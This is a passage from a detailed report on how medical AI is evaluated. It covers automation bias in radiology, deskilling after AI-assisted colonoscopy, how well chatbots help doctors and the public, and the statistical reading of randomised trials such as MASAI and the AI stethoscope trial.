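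The reports also cannot establish a cause. They show that the device was in use when something went wrong, but sinus surgeons work close to the brain and major arteries, and they sometimes injured patients before navigation systems existed. To find out whether the AI caused the injuries, investigators would need the system's logs from each operation, to see whether it displayed the wrong position, and injury rates for similar operations with and without the AI. *Methodologies for generating and evaluating clinical and performance evidence*, a review of how regulators assess devices, lists under-reporting, missing denominators and late detection among the weaknesses of such surveillance data, and notes that researchers generally use the data to spot trends and suggest hypotheses.

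These reports also over-represent failures that people can see. A surgeon notices when an instrument is in the wrong place. When a sepsis model misses a case, or a radiologist passes a mammogram that the AI wrongly marked as normal, the error looks like any other late diagnosis, and staff have little reason to report the software. A low number of reports about such a product is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

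## Doctors and patients working with a model

Most medical models advise a person, who then makes the decision. An accurate model is of little use if doctors ignore it when it is right, and it can do damage if they follow it when it is wrong. The accuracy of a doctor using a model depends on both:

accuracy with the model = (share of cases the model gets right × doctor's accuracy on those cases) + (share it gets wrong × doctor's accuracy on those cases)

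Suppose a model is right in 90% of cases, and two doctors each get 85% right without it. With the model, the first doctor gets 95% of cases right when the model is right and 60% when it is wrong, or 91.5% overall. The second gets 85% right when the model is right and 20% when it is wrong, or 78.5% overall. The model raises the first doctor's accuracy by 6.5 percentage points and lowers the second's by the same amount, but a validation study would report only the model's 90% accuracy.

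Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. The opposite error also occurs. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, calls it algorithmic aversion.

### Deliberately wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard code that guides what happens to the patient next. The researchers chose a suggested category for each image and presented it as the output of an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes below come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

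| Readers | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These falls overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions, because they are measured against accuracy with correct suggestions and nobody read the images without one. If inexperienced readers would have scored 60% alone, for example, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. The table also shows that readers rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions, which has attracted much less attention.

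The experiment is good evidence that experienced radiologists can be misled. But it can't show how often this happens in a clinic, because an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than a hospital would accept and no patient's care depended on the answers.

A real system can also mislead readers by failing to mark a cancer. A Nottingham team tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, gives the readers' median experience as 14 years. They assessed 60 cases alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the tool failed to mark 14 of the cancers. On those cases, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the tool and 39% with it.

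The readers' gaze changed much less than their decisions. On the missed cancers, they fixed their eyes on the image 0.44 times a second with the tool and 0.47 times without it. They may have looked at many of the same places but judged them less suspicious because the tool had marked nothing there.

Unexpectedly, readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% on healthy breasts that the tool had wrongly marked. In one such case, six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when reading without the tool, but only two did after seeing its marks. The marks carried scores of 35% or less, which may have reassured the readers.

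The researchers chose cases rich in AI errors, so the net effect on ordinary screening could be quite different. Suppose a tool misses 10% of cancers and readers' sensitivity on those cancers falls by 32 percentage points. Overall sensitivity would then fall by 3.2 points, which a gain of about 3.6 points on the other 90% of cancers would offset. A gain of that size is plausible. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, readers had a higher average AUROC with an AI tool than without one on mammograms from 75 women with cancer and 75 without.

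Bad advice can mislead doctors whether it comes from a person or an AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A hospital therefore can't expect to solve the problem just by reminding staff that the advice came from a machine.

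### Which readers benefit

Evidence is mixed on whether experience protects doctors from a model's mistakes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI marks, some of them false. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely marked scans as unremarkable when reading without AI, and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. However, each percentage comes from only 30 readings, and automation bias did affect Dratsch's very experienced radiologists.

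*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger test, with 140 radiologists, 324 patients and 15 findings on chest X-rays. The radiologists stated a probability for each finding, and the researchers measured error as the distance from a reference probability, on a scale of 0 to 100. Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. With AI, one radiologist's error shrank by 1.4 points and another's grew by 1.3. After the researchers corrected for measurement noise, errors shrank by about 0.5 points on average for the half who gained most and grew by about 0.4 for the other half.

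Neither years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging nor previous use of AI predicted which radiologists would gain from using the AI. This does not contradict the experiments on wrong suggestions, because those measured only how readers responded to errors. Experienced readers may resist more bad advice but also have less to gain from good advice. Radiologists gained less or did worse when the AI's prediction was further from the truth.

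Yu and colleagues also found no reliable sign that weaker radiologists gain more from AI help, although people often assume that they do. Measuring skill and improvement on the same cases can wrongly support this assumption, because a radiologist who happens to do badly on those cases unaided will look weak, and will probably do better on them the second time whether or not the AI helps. Weaker radiologists seemed to gain more when the researchers used the same cases for both measurements, and the result was highly significant, but the relation was no longer significant when they used separate cases.

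A hospital therefore can't use seniority to decide who should have a tool. It would have to measure each reader's performance with and without the tool, which takes many cases when the effects are this small. Some tools may not help much on average either. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis for Breast Cancer*, a meta-analysis on three-dimensional mammography, found that AI assistance did not significantly improve the performance of junior or senior radiologists.

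*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies to identify what makes assisted decisions better or worse. Experienced clinicians seemed to benefit less, though not consistently, and people's existing attitudes to AI affected whether they took its advice. The AI's explanations increased trust even in wrong recommendations, so they sometimes worsened the combined performance of person and AI. Jackson and colleagues recommend that researchers stop trying to raise trust in general and study how to get clinicians to rely on a model's advice only when that is warranted.

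### Colonoscopy after three months with AI

Doctors who rely on a model may do worse without it. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced software that marks polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. Because a trial was under way, the software was switched on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced, excluding each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction.

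The outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

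The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points), and it persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex. But much else changed between the two periods, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the AI.

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. For more than a third of patients in both periods, the records lacked a reason for the examination, so the researchers could not fully adjust for differences between the two groups. They also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the instrument. Busier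 doctors may have hurried, which would lower detection even if their skill had not declined.

The last row of the table is a further reason for doubt. In randomised trials, doctors generally find more adenomas with this kind of software, yet the doctors here found fewer with it than they had found without it a few months earlier. That is what one would expect if the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that exposure to AI had made doctors worse at finding adenomas without it, and that the same effect may have exaggerated the benefit in earlier trials. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that the claim about earlier trials is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

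The decline was also steepest at the two centres that started with the highest detection rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. A group of doctors who never used the software, followed over the same months, would have helped separate these explanations.

A Norwegian study with a different design found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% after they stopped. For the seven inexperienced doctors, the rate was 31.9% before, 39.5% during and 36.3% after,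 but only the improvement during AI use was significant after adjustment.

The Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish one. The interval for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors took part for about two years, so ordinary learning may have hidden some loss. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade once the software is gone. Routine use of AI quite possibly makes doctors less attentive on days without it, but whether they lose skill is an open question.

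### Examination scores and conversations

Language models have made the gap between the model and its user more obvious, because they can do so well alone. Several answer around 90% of medical examination questions correctly. But an examination question contains the relevant facts and usually a list of possible answers, whereas in a consultation someone has to decide which facts to mention and what to do with the reply.

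In 2024, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. Experts graded the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Sánchez reports that the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, with a 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference of −4 to 8 points. That interval rules out a large benefit on these cases but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

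The trial is weak evidence that physicians should leave diagnosis to the model. It used only six cases, and doctors had already gathered and written up all the information in them, which is much of the work of diagnosis. The trial also didn't measure why the physicians gained so little from the model. They may have asked poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the 92% is weak evidence of how current models would perform.

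Members of the public have a harder task, because they may not know which symptoms matter. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what the condition might be and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

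| Task | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Choosing the right level of care | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than the control group. They often left out important details, and when a model mentioned the right condition, they didn't always include it in their answer. The researchers also had a second language model play the patient, which is a cheap and common way to test chatbots, but the results did not predict how real people would do. Developers have since replaced all three models. A newer one might ask better questions, but a higher examination score would not be evidence that it does.

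The most encouraging result comes from routine care in Nairobi. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues compared clinicians with and without an assistant built on GPT-4o across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health. The assistant checked the clinician's notes in the background and interrupted only when it detected a possible serious problem. Physicians who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant.

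Those reviewers judged care from the notes, and an assistant that prompts people to write fuller notes could make care look better than it was. The study did not show a significant improvement in patient outcomes. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, took part in the research. Even so, this is better evidence about practice than any exam score, because the clinicians were treating real patients. But GPT-4o has been superseded, and a clinic that installs a newer model can't assume that it will produce the same alerts or that staff will respond to them the same way.

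### How language models fail differently

An ordinary image model gives the same output every time it receives the same image. A chatbot usually draws each word, or part of a word, at random from a list of likely ones, so the same question can produce different answers. If a chatbot answers a question correctly 90% of the time, five patients who ask it have only a 59% chance of all getting a correct answer. Testing the chatbot once on each question would not show how often it answers that question correctly.

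The wording of a question also affects the reply, because every word in the question changes the probabilities of the words in the reply. In the Oxford study, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain to the chatbot in very similar terms. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

Language models also invent facts and elaborate on other people's mistakes. For *Multi-model assurance analysis* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues wrote 300 short medical cases that each contained one made-up detail, such as a laboratory test that doesn't exist. Six models accepted or built on the false detail in 50% to 82% of their answers, depending on the model. Telling the models to use only validated information lowered the average from 66% to 44%. These rates are for models from 2025 or earlier, tested on cases designed to mislead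 them. Ordinary questions would probably produce far fewer inventions, but patients do misremember the names of tests and drugs, so the cases are not entirely artificial.

Errors in ordinary use can be harder to spot. A student who reads an inadequate summary of a disease, for example, would have little way of knowing that it is inadequate. Sánchez cites a study in which experts assessed GPT-4's teaching summaries of 184 diseases and judged 56% good enough, 28% partly deficient and 16% inadequate.

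### A person who checks the output

The usual answer to all these failures is to keep a person in charge who checks the model's outputs. The protection this gives depends on how many wrong outputs the person corrects and how many right ones they overturn. Suppose a system makes suggestions for 1,000 mammograms and gets 50 wrong, and readers respond as they did in Dratsch's experiment.

| Reader | Wrong suggestions corrected (of 50) | Right suggestions overturned (of 950) |
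|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 10 | 193 |
| Very experienced | 23 | 168 |

On these numbers, checking would add more errors than it removed. This shouldn't be taken as a forecast, because the experiment used a different mix of right and wrong suggestions, and a change of one BI-RADS category may not always affect the patient's care. But "a radiologist reviews every result" is an incomplete description of a safeguard, because the radiologist may approve most of the errors.

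Some outputs are also much easier to check than others. A doctor can check a marked polyp in a second or two, but has to inspect the whole bowel, as if the software weren't there, to find one it missed. Sánchez suggests that checking a chatbot's diagnosis is similarly demanding because it takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. This would explain why physicians gained so little from GPT-4, though no trial has tested the explanation directly.

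Training physicians to use AI is sensible, but apparently it doesn't fully protect them from a model's errors. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half could consult unaltered suggestions from a language model, while the others received suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious errors in three of six cases. The second group reasoned less accurately. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show how much worse they would have done. Because the errors were planted, the result depends less than most on which model the researchers used.

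RSNA reports that Dratsch recommends showing readers how confident the system is and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. Showing confidence works only if it is well calibrated, and language models have presented many of their worst errors with high confidence. Accountability may encourage care, but it doesn't give doctors a new way to tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

Having doctors reach a view before they see the model's output looks more promising. The model can't shape that first view, and a disagreement is a reason to re-examine the case. The Kenyan assistant worked roughly like this. It checked the clinician's work, so even when it flagged nothing, the clinician had at least already thought about the patient. The arrangement could still weaken over time if clinicians began to rely on the assistant to catch their mistakes.

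Sánchez proposes tracking how often clinicians override a model and regularly testing how well they perform without it, although nobody has yet shown that either measure protects patients. An override rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether the clinician or the model was right. A rate near zero could mean that the model is excellent or that nobody is checking it. A hospital could tell which by slipping in old cases with known diagnoses and wrong model suggestions, then counting how many of the errors staff catch.

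## Randomised trials

A randomised trial measures the combined effect of a model's accuracy, the way staff respond to it and the treatment that follows. Researchers randomly assign patients to care with the model or to ordinary care, then compare how the two groups fare. With enough patients, the groups start out much alike, even in ways that nobody recorded. If they later differ by more than chance would explain, the use of the model is the likely cause. Randomisation avoids the weakness of PRAIM, the German screening study in which radiologists chose when to use the AI.

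Under the intention-to-treat rule, researchers analyse each patient in the group that chance assigned, even if the software crashed or the doctor ignored it. Moving those patients to the other group would undo the randomisation, and crashes and ignored alerts also happen when hospitals use the product outside a trial. But the trial then measures only the combined effect of the model and how it was used. If patients do no better, the result alone doesn't show whether the model was wrong or nobody used it.

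### Assigning patients or whole clinics

Most trials randomise individual patients. If the same doctor treats both groups, what the doctor learns from the model with one patient can affect the care of the next. A cluster trial avoids this by randomising whole clinics, wards or teams. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes one with 120 American primary care teams and 22,641 patients. The software examined electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, for signs of weak pumping. Teams with the software diagnosed this in 2.1% of patients, and teams without it in 1.6%.

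Cluster trials need more patients, because patients at one clinic share doctors and habits of care and so tell researchers less than the same number of unrelated patients would:

effective number of patients = actual number ÷ [1 + (patients per clinic − 1) × ICC]

A trial that randomises clinics can be less precise than one that randomises the same number of patients individually. The loss depends on clinic size and on the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of all variation in the outcome that comes from differences between clinics. With an ICC of 0.01, a trial of 20 clinics with 1,000 patients each is only about as precise as one that randomises 1,820 patients individually. Spreading the same 20,000 patients over 40 clinics raises that number to about 3,340.

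### From faster care to fewer deaths

Trials also differ in the outcomes they measure. The examples below come from *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 31 randomised trials. A hazard ratio compares how fast an event occurs in two groups, and a ratio below 1 means it occurred less often with AI.

| Trial | Patients | Outcome | Result with AI |
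|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke scans, US | 243 | Time from arrival to the start of clot removal | 11 minutes shorter |
| ECGs in hospital, Taiwan | 520 | New prescriptions of drugs that prevent clots | Hazard ratio 1.85 (1.11 to 3.07) |
| Stroke decision support, China | 21,603 | New stroke, heart attack or vascular death within three months | Hazard ratio 0.74 (0.58 to 0.93) |
| ECG alerts in hospital, Taiwan | 15,965 | Death within 90 days | Hazard ratio 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99) |

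The top two rows show process outcomes, and the bottom two show patient outcomes. Researchers like process outcomes because trials that measure them need fewer patients. Every stroke patient who has a clot removed has a waiting time, so 243 patients were enough to detect a difference of 11 minutes. Few patients in any group die within 90 days, so detecting a difference in deaths takes more patients.

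One process outcome can also improve without the others. In the 520-patient trial, doctors with AI diagnosed more atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes) and prescribed more anti-clotting drugs, but they did not arrange significantly more heart ultrasounds or visits to cardiologists. In an older American trial, software that searched medical records for atrial fibrillation did not significantly increase prescriptions for these drugs.

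### MASAI

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested AI in Sweden's national breast screening programme. It enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, and only 172 of those who came for screening declined to take part. Software in the hospital's image archive randomly assigned each woman to a group after the radiographer had taken her mammogram, so neither the woman nor the radiographer knew which group she was in. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Europe.

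In the other group, a deep learning system called Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe what happened next:

1. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
2. For scores of 8 to 10, the system also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists looked at the image without the marks before turning them on, though they could see the score from the start.
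3. The system flagged roughly the top 1% as extra high risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The researchers hoped that a low score would make radiologists less inclined to recall healthy women and that a high score would make them look harder. The radiologists did not automatically recall women with high scores. They recalled only 38.9% of those flagged as extra high risk, according to Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*.

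The same 16 radiologists read scans for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read. If working with AI had made them worse at reading without it, they would have found fewer cancers in the control group, and the AI would have looked better than it was. There is little sign of this, because they found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the control group, about the same as in the programme before the trial.

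The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a screening that did not find them. Some were visible on the earlier mammogram, and others grew quickly afterwards. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

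| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The best-established benefit is the 44% cut in reading work. The researchers did not time the radiologists, but Lång and colleagues assume a rate of 50 mammograms an hour, which would make the reduction about 970 hours. Radiologists also found 29% more cancers at screening (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false alarms.

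### Why "12% fewer interval cancers" overstates the result

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer interval cancers. *MASAI RCT* (2026), from ScreenPoint Medical, the company that makes Transpara, put the figure in its headline. Hall's trade article, *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval Breast Cancer* (2026), mentioned "significant decreases".

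The 12% reduction in interval cancers is a difference of 11 women, 82 in the AI group against 93 in the control group. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 41% of the time (p = 0.41). The ratio between the groups was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives an absolute difference equivalent to 21 fewer per 100,000 women, with an interval from 70 fewer to 28 more. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, rightly calls the reduction nonsignificant.

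MASAI was mainly a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Removing the second reader for most mammograms could let more cancers go undetected, but it would save so much work that the researchers chose to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, or about 35 more per 100,000 women at the control group's rate. The whole confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates therefore had to be below 1.20. Its upper limit was 1.18, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed. The researchers also planned to test whether it was better than double reading, but the data did not show that it was.

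A trial would need about 1.2 million women, eleven times as many as MASAI had, for an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in interval cancers from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women. The claim of 27% fewer aggressive interval cancers rests on even smaller numbers, 43 against 59. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in nine, and Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as a description.

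The increase in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but part of it probably comes from how sensitivity is calculated. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it is 338 ÷ 420 with AI and 262 ÷ 355 without. The trial assigned women to the groups at random, so about the same number in each should have had cancer. Yet doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in the AI group over the whole period, a gap that chance alone would produce only about 2% of the time. Many of the extra cancers found with AI would probably not have come to light within two years otherwise, and some might never have done so, but the formula counts each of them as a success. If the AI group had also had 355 cancers, with 82 of them missed, its sensitivity would have been 76.9%. Its advantage over the control group would then have been 3.1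 percentage points instead of 6.7, all of it due to having 11 fewer interval cancers.

### What MASAI leaves open

Finding a cancer years before it causes symptoms can save a woman's life, but some of the cancers found would never have made her ill. Detecting these is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to surgery she didn't need. The types of cancer found are mixed evidence on whether AI increases overdiagnosis. Each group had 3 low-grade in situ cancers, which have not spread into nearby tissue and may never do so, while AI raised the number of high-grade ones from 20 to 32. Among invasive cancers, though, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. Later screening rounds should help to show how much overdiagnosis there is, because if AI mostly finds cancers sooner, radiologists should find fewer in the same women next time, and if the AI group's surplus never shrinks,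 much of it is overdiagnosis.

The MASAI trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Kristina Lång, who led it, says in Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is a very good stand-in for mortality. Even if she is right, the trial did not establish that this rate fell, so it gives only weak grounds for expecting fewer deaths.

The results may also not apply elsewhere. All the readings took place at one centre in Malmö, with one make of mammography machine and one AI product. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. Swedish radiologists recall unusually few women, about 2% in this trial. In a country where radiologists recall many more, the same marks might add to the false alarms. Where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI could not reduce the workload by removing a second reading.

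### A stethoscope that changed nothing measurable

A 2026 British trial of an AI stethoscope covered 1,553,175 patients, more than nine in ten of the patients in Ong and colleagues' review. The device is meant to detect weak pumping of the heart, atrial fibrillation and faulty heart valves during an ordinary examination. The protocol, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, describes a plan to randomise up to 200 general practices in London and Wales. Half would continue usual care, and the other half would have the stethoscopes available for clinicians to use when they chose.

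Practices with the stethoscopes recorded new diagnoses of heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of practices without them (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). The trial found no increase, and one larger than about 2% is unlikely.

Low use could explain a result like this even if the device works. The trial counted diagnoses among all the patients at each practice, including those whom nobody examined with the stethoscope. Roughly:

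overall increase = share of usual diagnoses that come from the patients examined × increase among those patients

If the device doubled diagnoses among the patients examined, the overall increase could stay within 2% only if those patients would normally account for no more than 2% of diagnoses. If they accounted for 20%, the device could have raised diagnoses among them by at most 10%. So the less clinicians used the device, the larger an undetected benefit could be.

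That makes a hidden benefit possible but doesn't show there was one. Doctors may have used the stethoscope mainly on patients they already suspected of having heart problems, or suspicious results may have led to a long wait for an ultrasound. Comparing the patients examined with the rest wouldn't settle the question either, because doctors use a stethoscope when a patient is breathless, and such patients have more heart failure anyway.

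A different trial suggests that a similar device can find disease when it reaches the right patients. Researchers in Nigeria randomised 1,195 women to an AI stethoscope and ECG or to ordinary pregnancy care. *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection* reports that the stethoscope doubled the detection of pregnancy-related heart muscle disease, though the estimate is imprecise (odds ratio 2.12, 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 4.27). Heart ultrasounds are also scarce in Nigeria, so doctors there would otherwise miss more cases than doctors in London. The Nigerian and British results are compatible, but a health service deciding whether to put a stethoscope in every practice should still give more weight to the British one, because the device helps patients only if doctors use it.

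### A trial that found fewer deaths

The Taiwanese ECG alert trial in the table is one of the few to report an effect on survival. Software examined hospital patients' ECGs and alerted doctors to patients at high risk. Patients in the AI group died within 90 days at a 17% lower rate than the others. If 4% of such patients would normally die in that time, this means about 7 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

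Death is a good outcome measure for a trial in which doctors know who has the AI, because their opinion of the software can't affect whether they record a death. But the confidence interval runs from 0.70 to 0.99, so the true reduction could be as small as 1%, and slightly different numbers of deaths would have made the result nonsignificant. Doctors must also have treated some patients sooner or watched them more closely after an alert, and doctors at another hospital might already do this without an alert.

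The Taiwanese system may have worked because its alerts reached doctors automatically, whereas British doctors had to pick up a device, but the trials also differed in patients, country and outcome. Ong and colleagues pooled three trials of software that interprets heart or brain scans and found 26% fewer major events such as heart attacks and deaths (95% confidence interval 4% to 42%), but the result was no longer statistically significant when any one of the trials was left out.

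### Colonoscopy

Researchers have run more trials of AI in colonoscopy and related examinations than in any other field. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) covers 86 trials of medical AI up to November 2023, 37 of them in gastroenterology. All 37 tested software that analyses live video to help the doctor, and 29 had a favourable main result.

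That record is less impressive than it looks. Four groups, three of them companies, ran 24 of the 37 trials. All but one used a measure of detection as the main outcome, such as the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp. Finding more polyps should prevent some cancers, but many small polyps would never have become cancer, and removing them takes time and carries some risk. Examinations took significantly longer with AI in 12 of the 32 trials that measured time, and were shorter in only two. A clinic with a long waiting list might therefore find more polyps per patient but examine fewer patients.

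The size of the benefit is also hard to state. In *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026) chose not to pool the results of six trials of polyp-detecting software because the software, the doctors' experience, the bowel preparation and the choice of patients differed between trials.

### Why most published trials are positive

| Review | Trials | Favourable main result |
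|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, all fields to 2023 | 86 | 70 (81%) |
| Ceccarelli and colleagues, all fields to January 2026 | 54 | 40 (74%) |
| Ong and colleagues, heart and circulation to April 2026 | 31 | 22 (71%) |

The reviews used different rules to choose trials, and some trials appear in more than one review, so the falling percentages don't show that AI is getting less effective. The high percentages also don't show that three in four AI products help patients. Han and colleagues think researchers probably leave some disappointing trials unpublished. In their review, 63% of trials took place at a single centre, and the median trial had 359 patients.

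The choice of outcome matters at least as much. All six trials in Ong and colleagues' review that measured how long a procedure took found that AI made it faster. Only three of the 31 trials had death, a new vascular event or the return of disease as their main outcome. All three were positive, which is encouraging, but each tested a different system, so they provide little evidence about whether another product would improve these outcomes.

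Ong and colleagues judged that seven of the 31 trials had a low risk of bias, 15 raised some concerns and nine had a high risk. The most common problem was that patients and doctors knew who had the AI. This knowledge does little to bias counts of deaths but can strongly bias counts of diagnoses, because a doctor who knows the software is in use may order more tests. Counting positive trials also gives the British stethoscope trial the same weight as a trial with 27 patients.

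### Speed, cost and software updates

Critics of randomised trials say they take too long, cost too much and test software that is obsolete by the time the results appear. MASAI supports at least the first complaint. It enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. Lund University says many Swedish regions have already begun to adopt the method, and once a region has done so, it is hard to find women for a control group.

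Much of the expense of a trial comes from recruiting patients and following them up, and a screening programme already does both. MASAI told women about the trial in their ordinary invitation letters, randomised them with existing software and identified cancers partly from a regional registry. It also required 48,444 fewer readings by radiologists than if two had read every woman's mammogram. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish trial that starts from routine screening. Researchers use AI to select women with a normal mammogram but a high risk score, randomly assign some of them to an MRI scan, and follow the women for 27 months to count advanced cancers.

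Trials can also take their outcomes from registries or routine medical records. The British stethoscope trial could follow 1.5 million people only because it used records the health service already kept. But such records contain only what doctors entered, so if a practice diagnoses heart failure and doesn't code it, the patient counts as not having it.

A hospital group that has already decided to adopt a product can still learn from its introduction by starting sites one after another in random order. This is a version of the stepped-wedge design planned for the LuAna trial and used in the American stroke trial in the table. Researchers have to compare sites within the same months, because care often improves over time for other reasons. The design suits software well, since most organisations can't install a product everywhere on the same day, but only two of Ong and colleagues' 31 trials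 used it.

Not every question needs a randomised trial. Han and colleagues point out that researchers can compare accuracy on X-rays by having the same images read with and without AI, which rules out differences between patients. This doesn't work in colonoscopy, because the doctor removes the polyps during the first examination. The method also can't measure patient outcomes in any field, because each patient gets only one course of treatment.

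The hardest objection to answer is that AI systems are updated after they are tested. Lång and colleagues argue that differences between radiologists probably matter more than differences between AI systems. If so, an old version's results would be a fair guide to a new version's. That may be too optimistic, since even retraining a model on the same data can change its behaviour. Transpara's makers had also set it to give about a tenth of mammograms a score of 10, but in Malmö only 7.2% got one. A new version that shifted this share would change how many women have a second reader. Ong and colleagues found that researchers often don't report which version they tested, so hospitals can't look it up.

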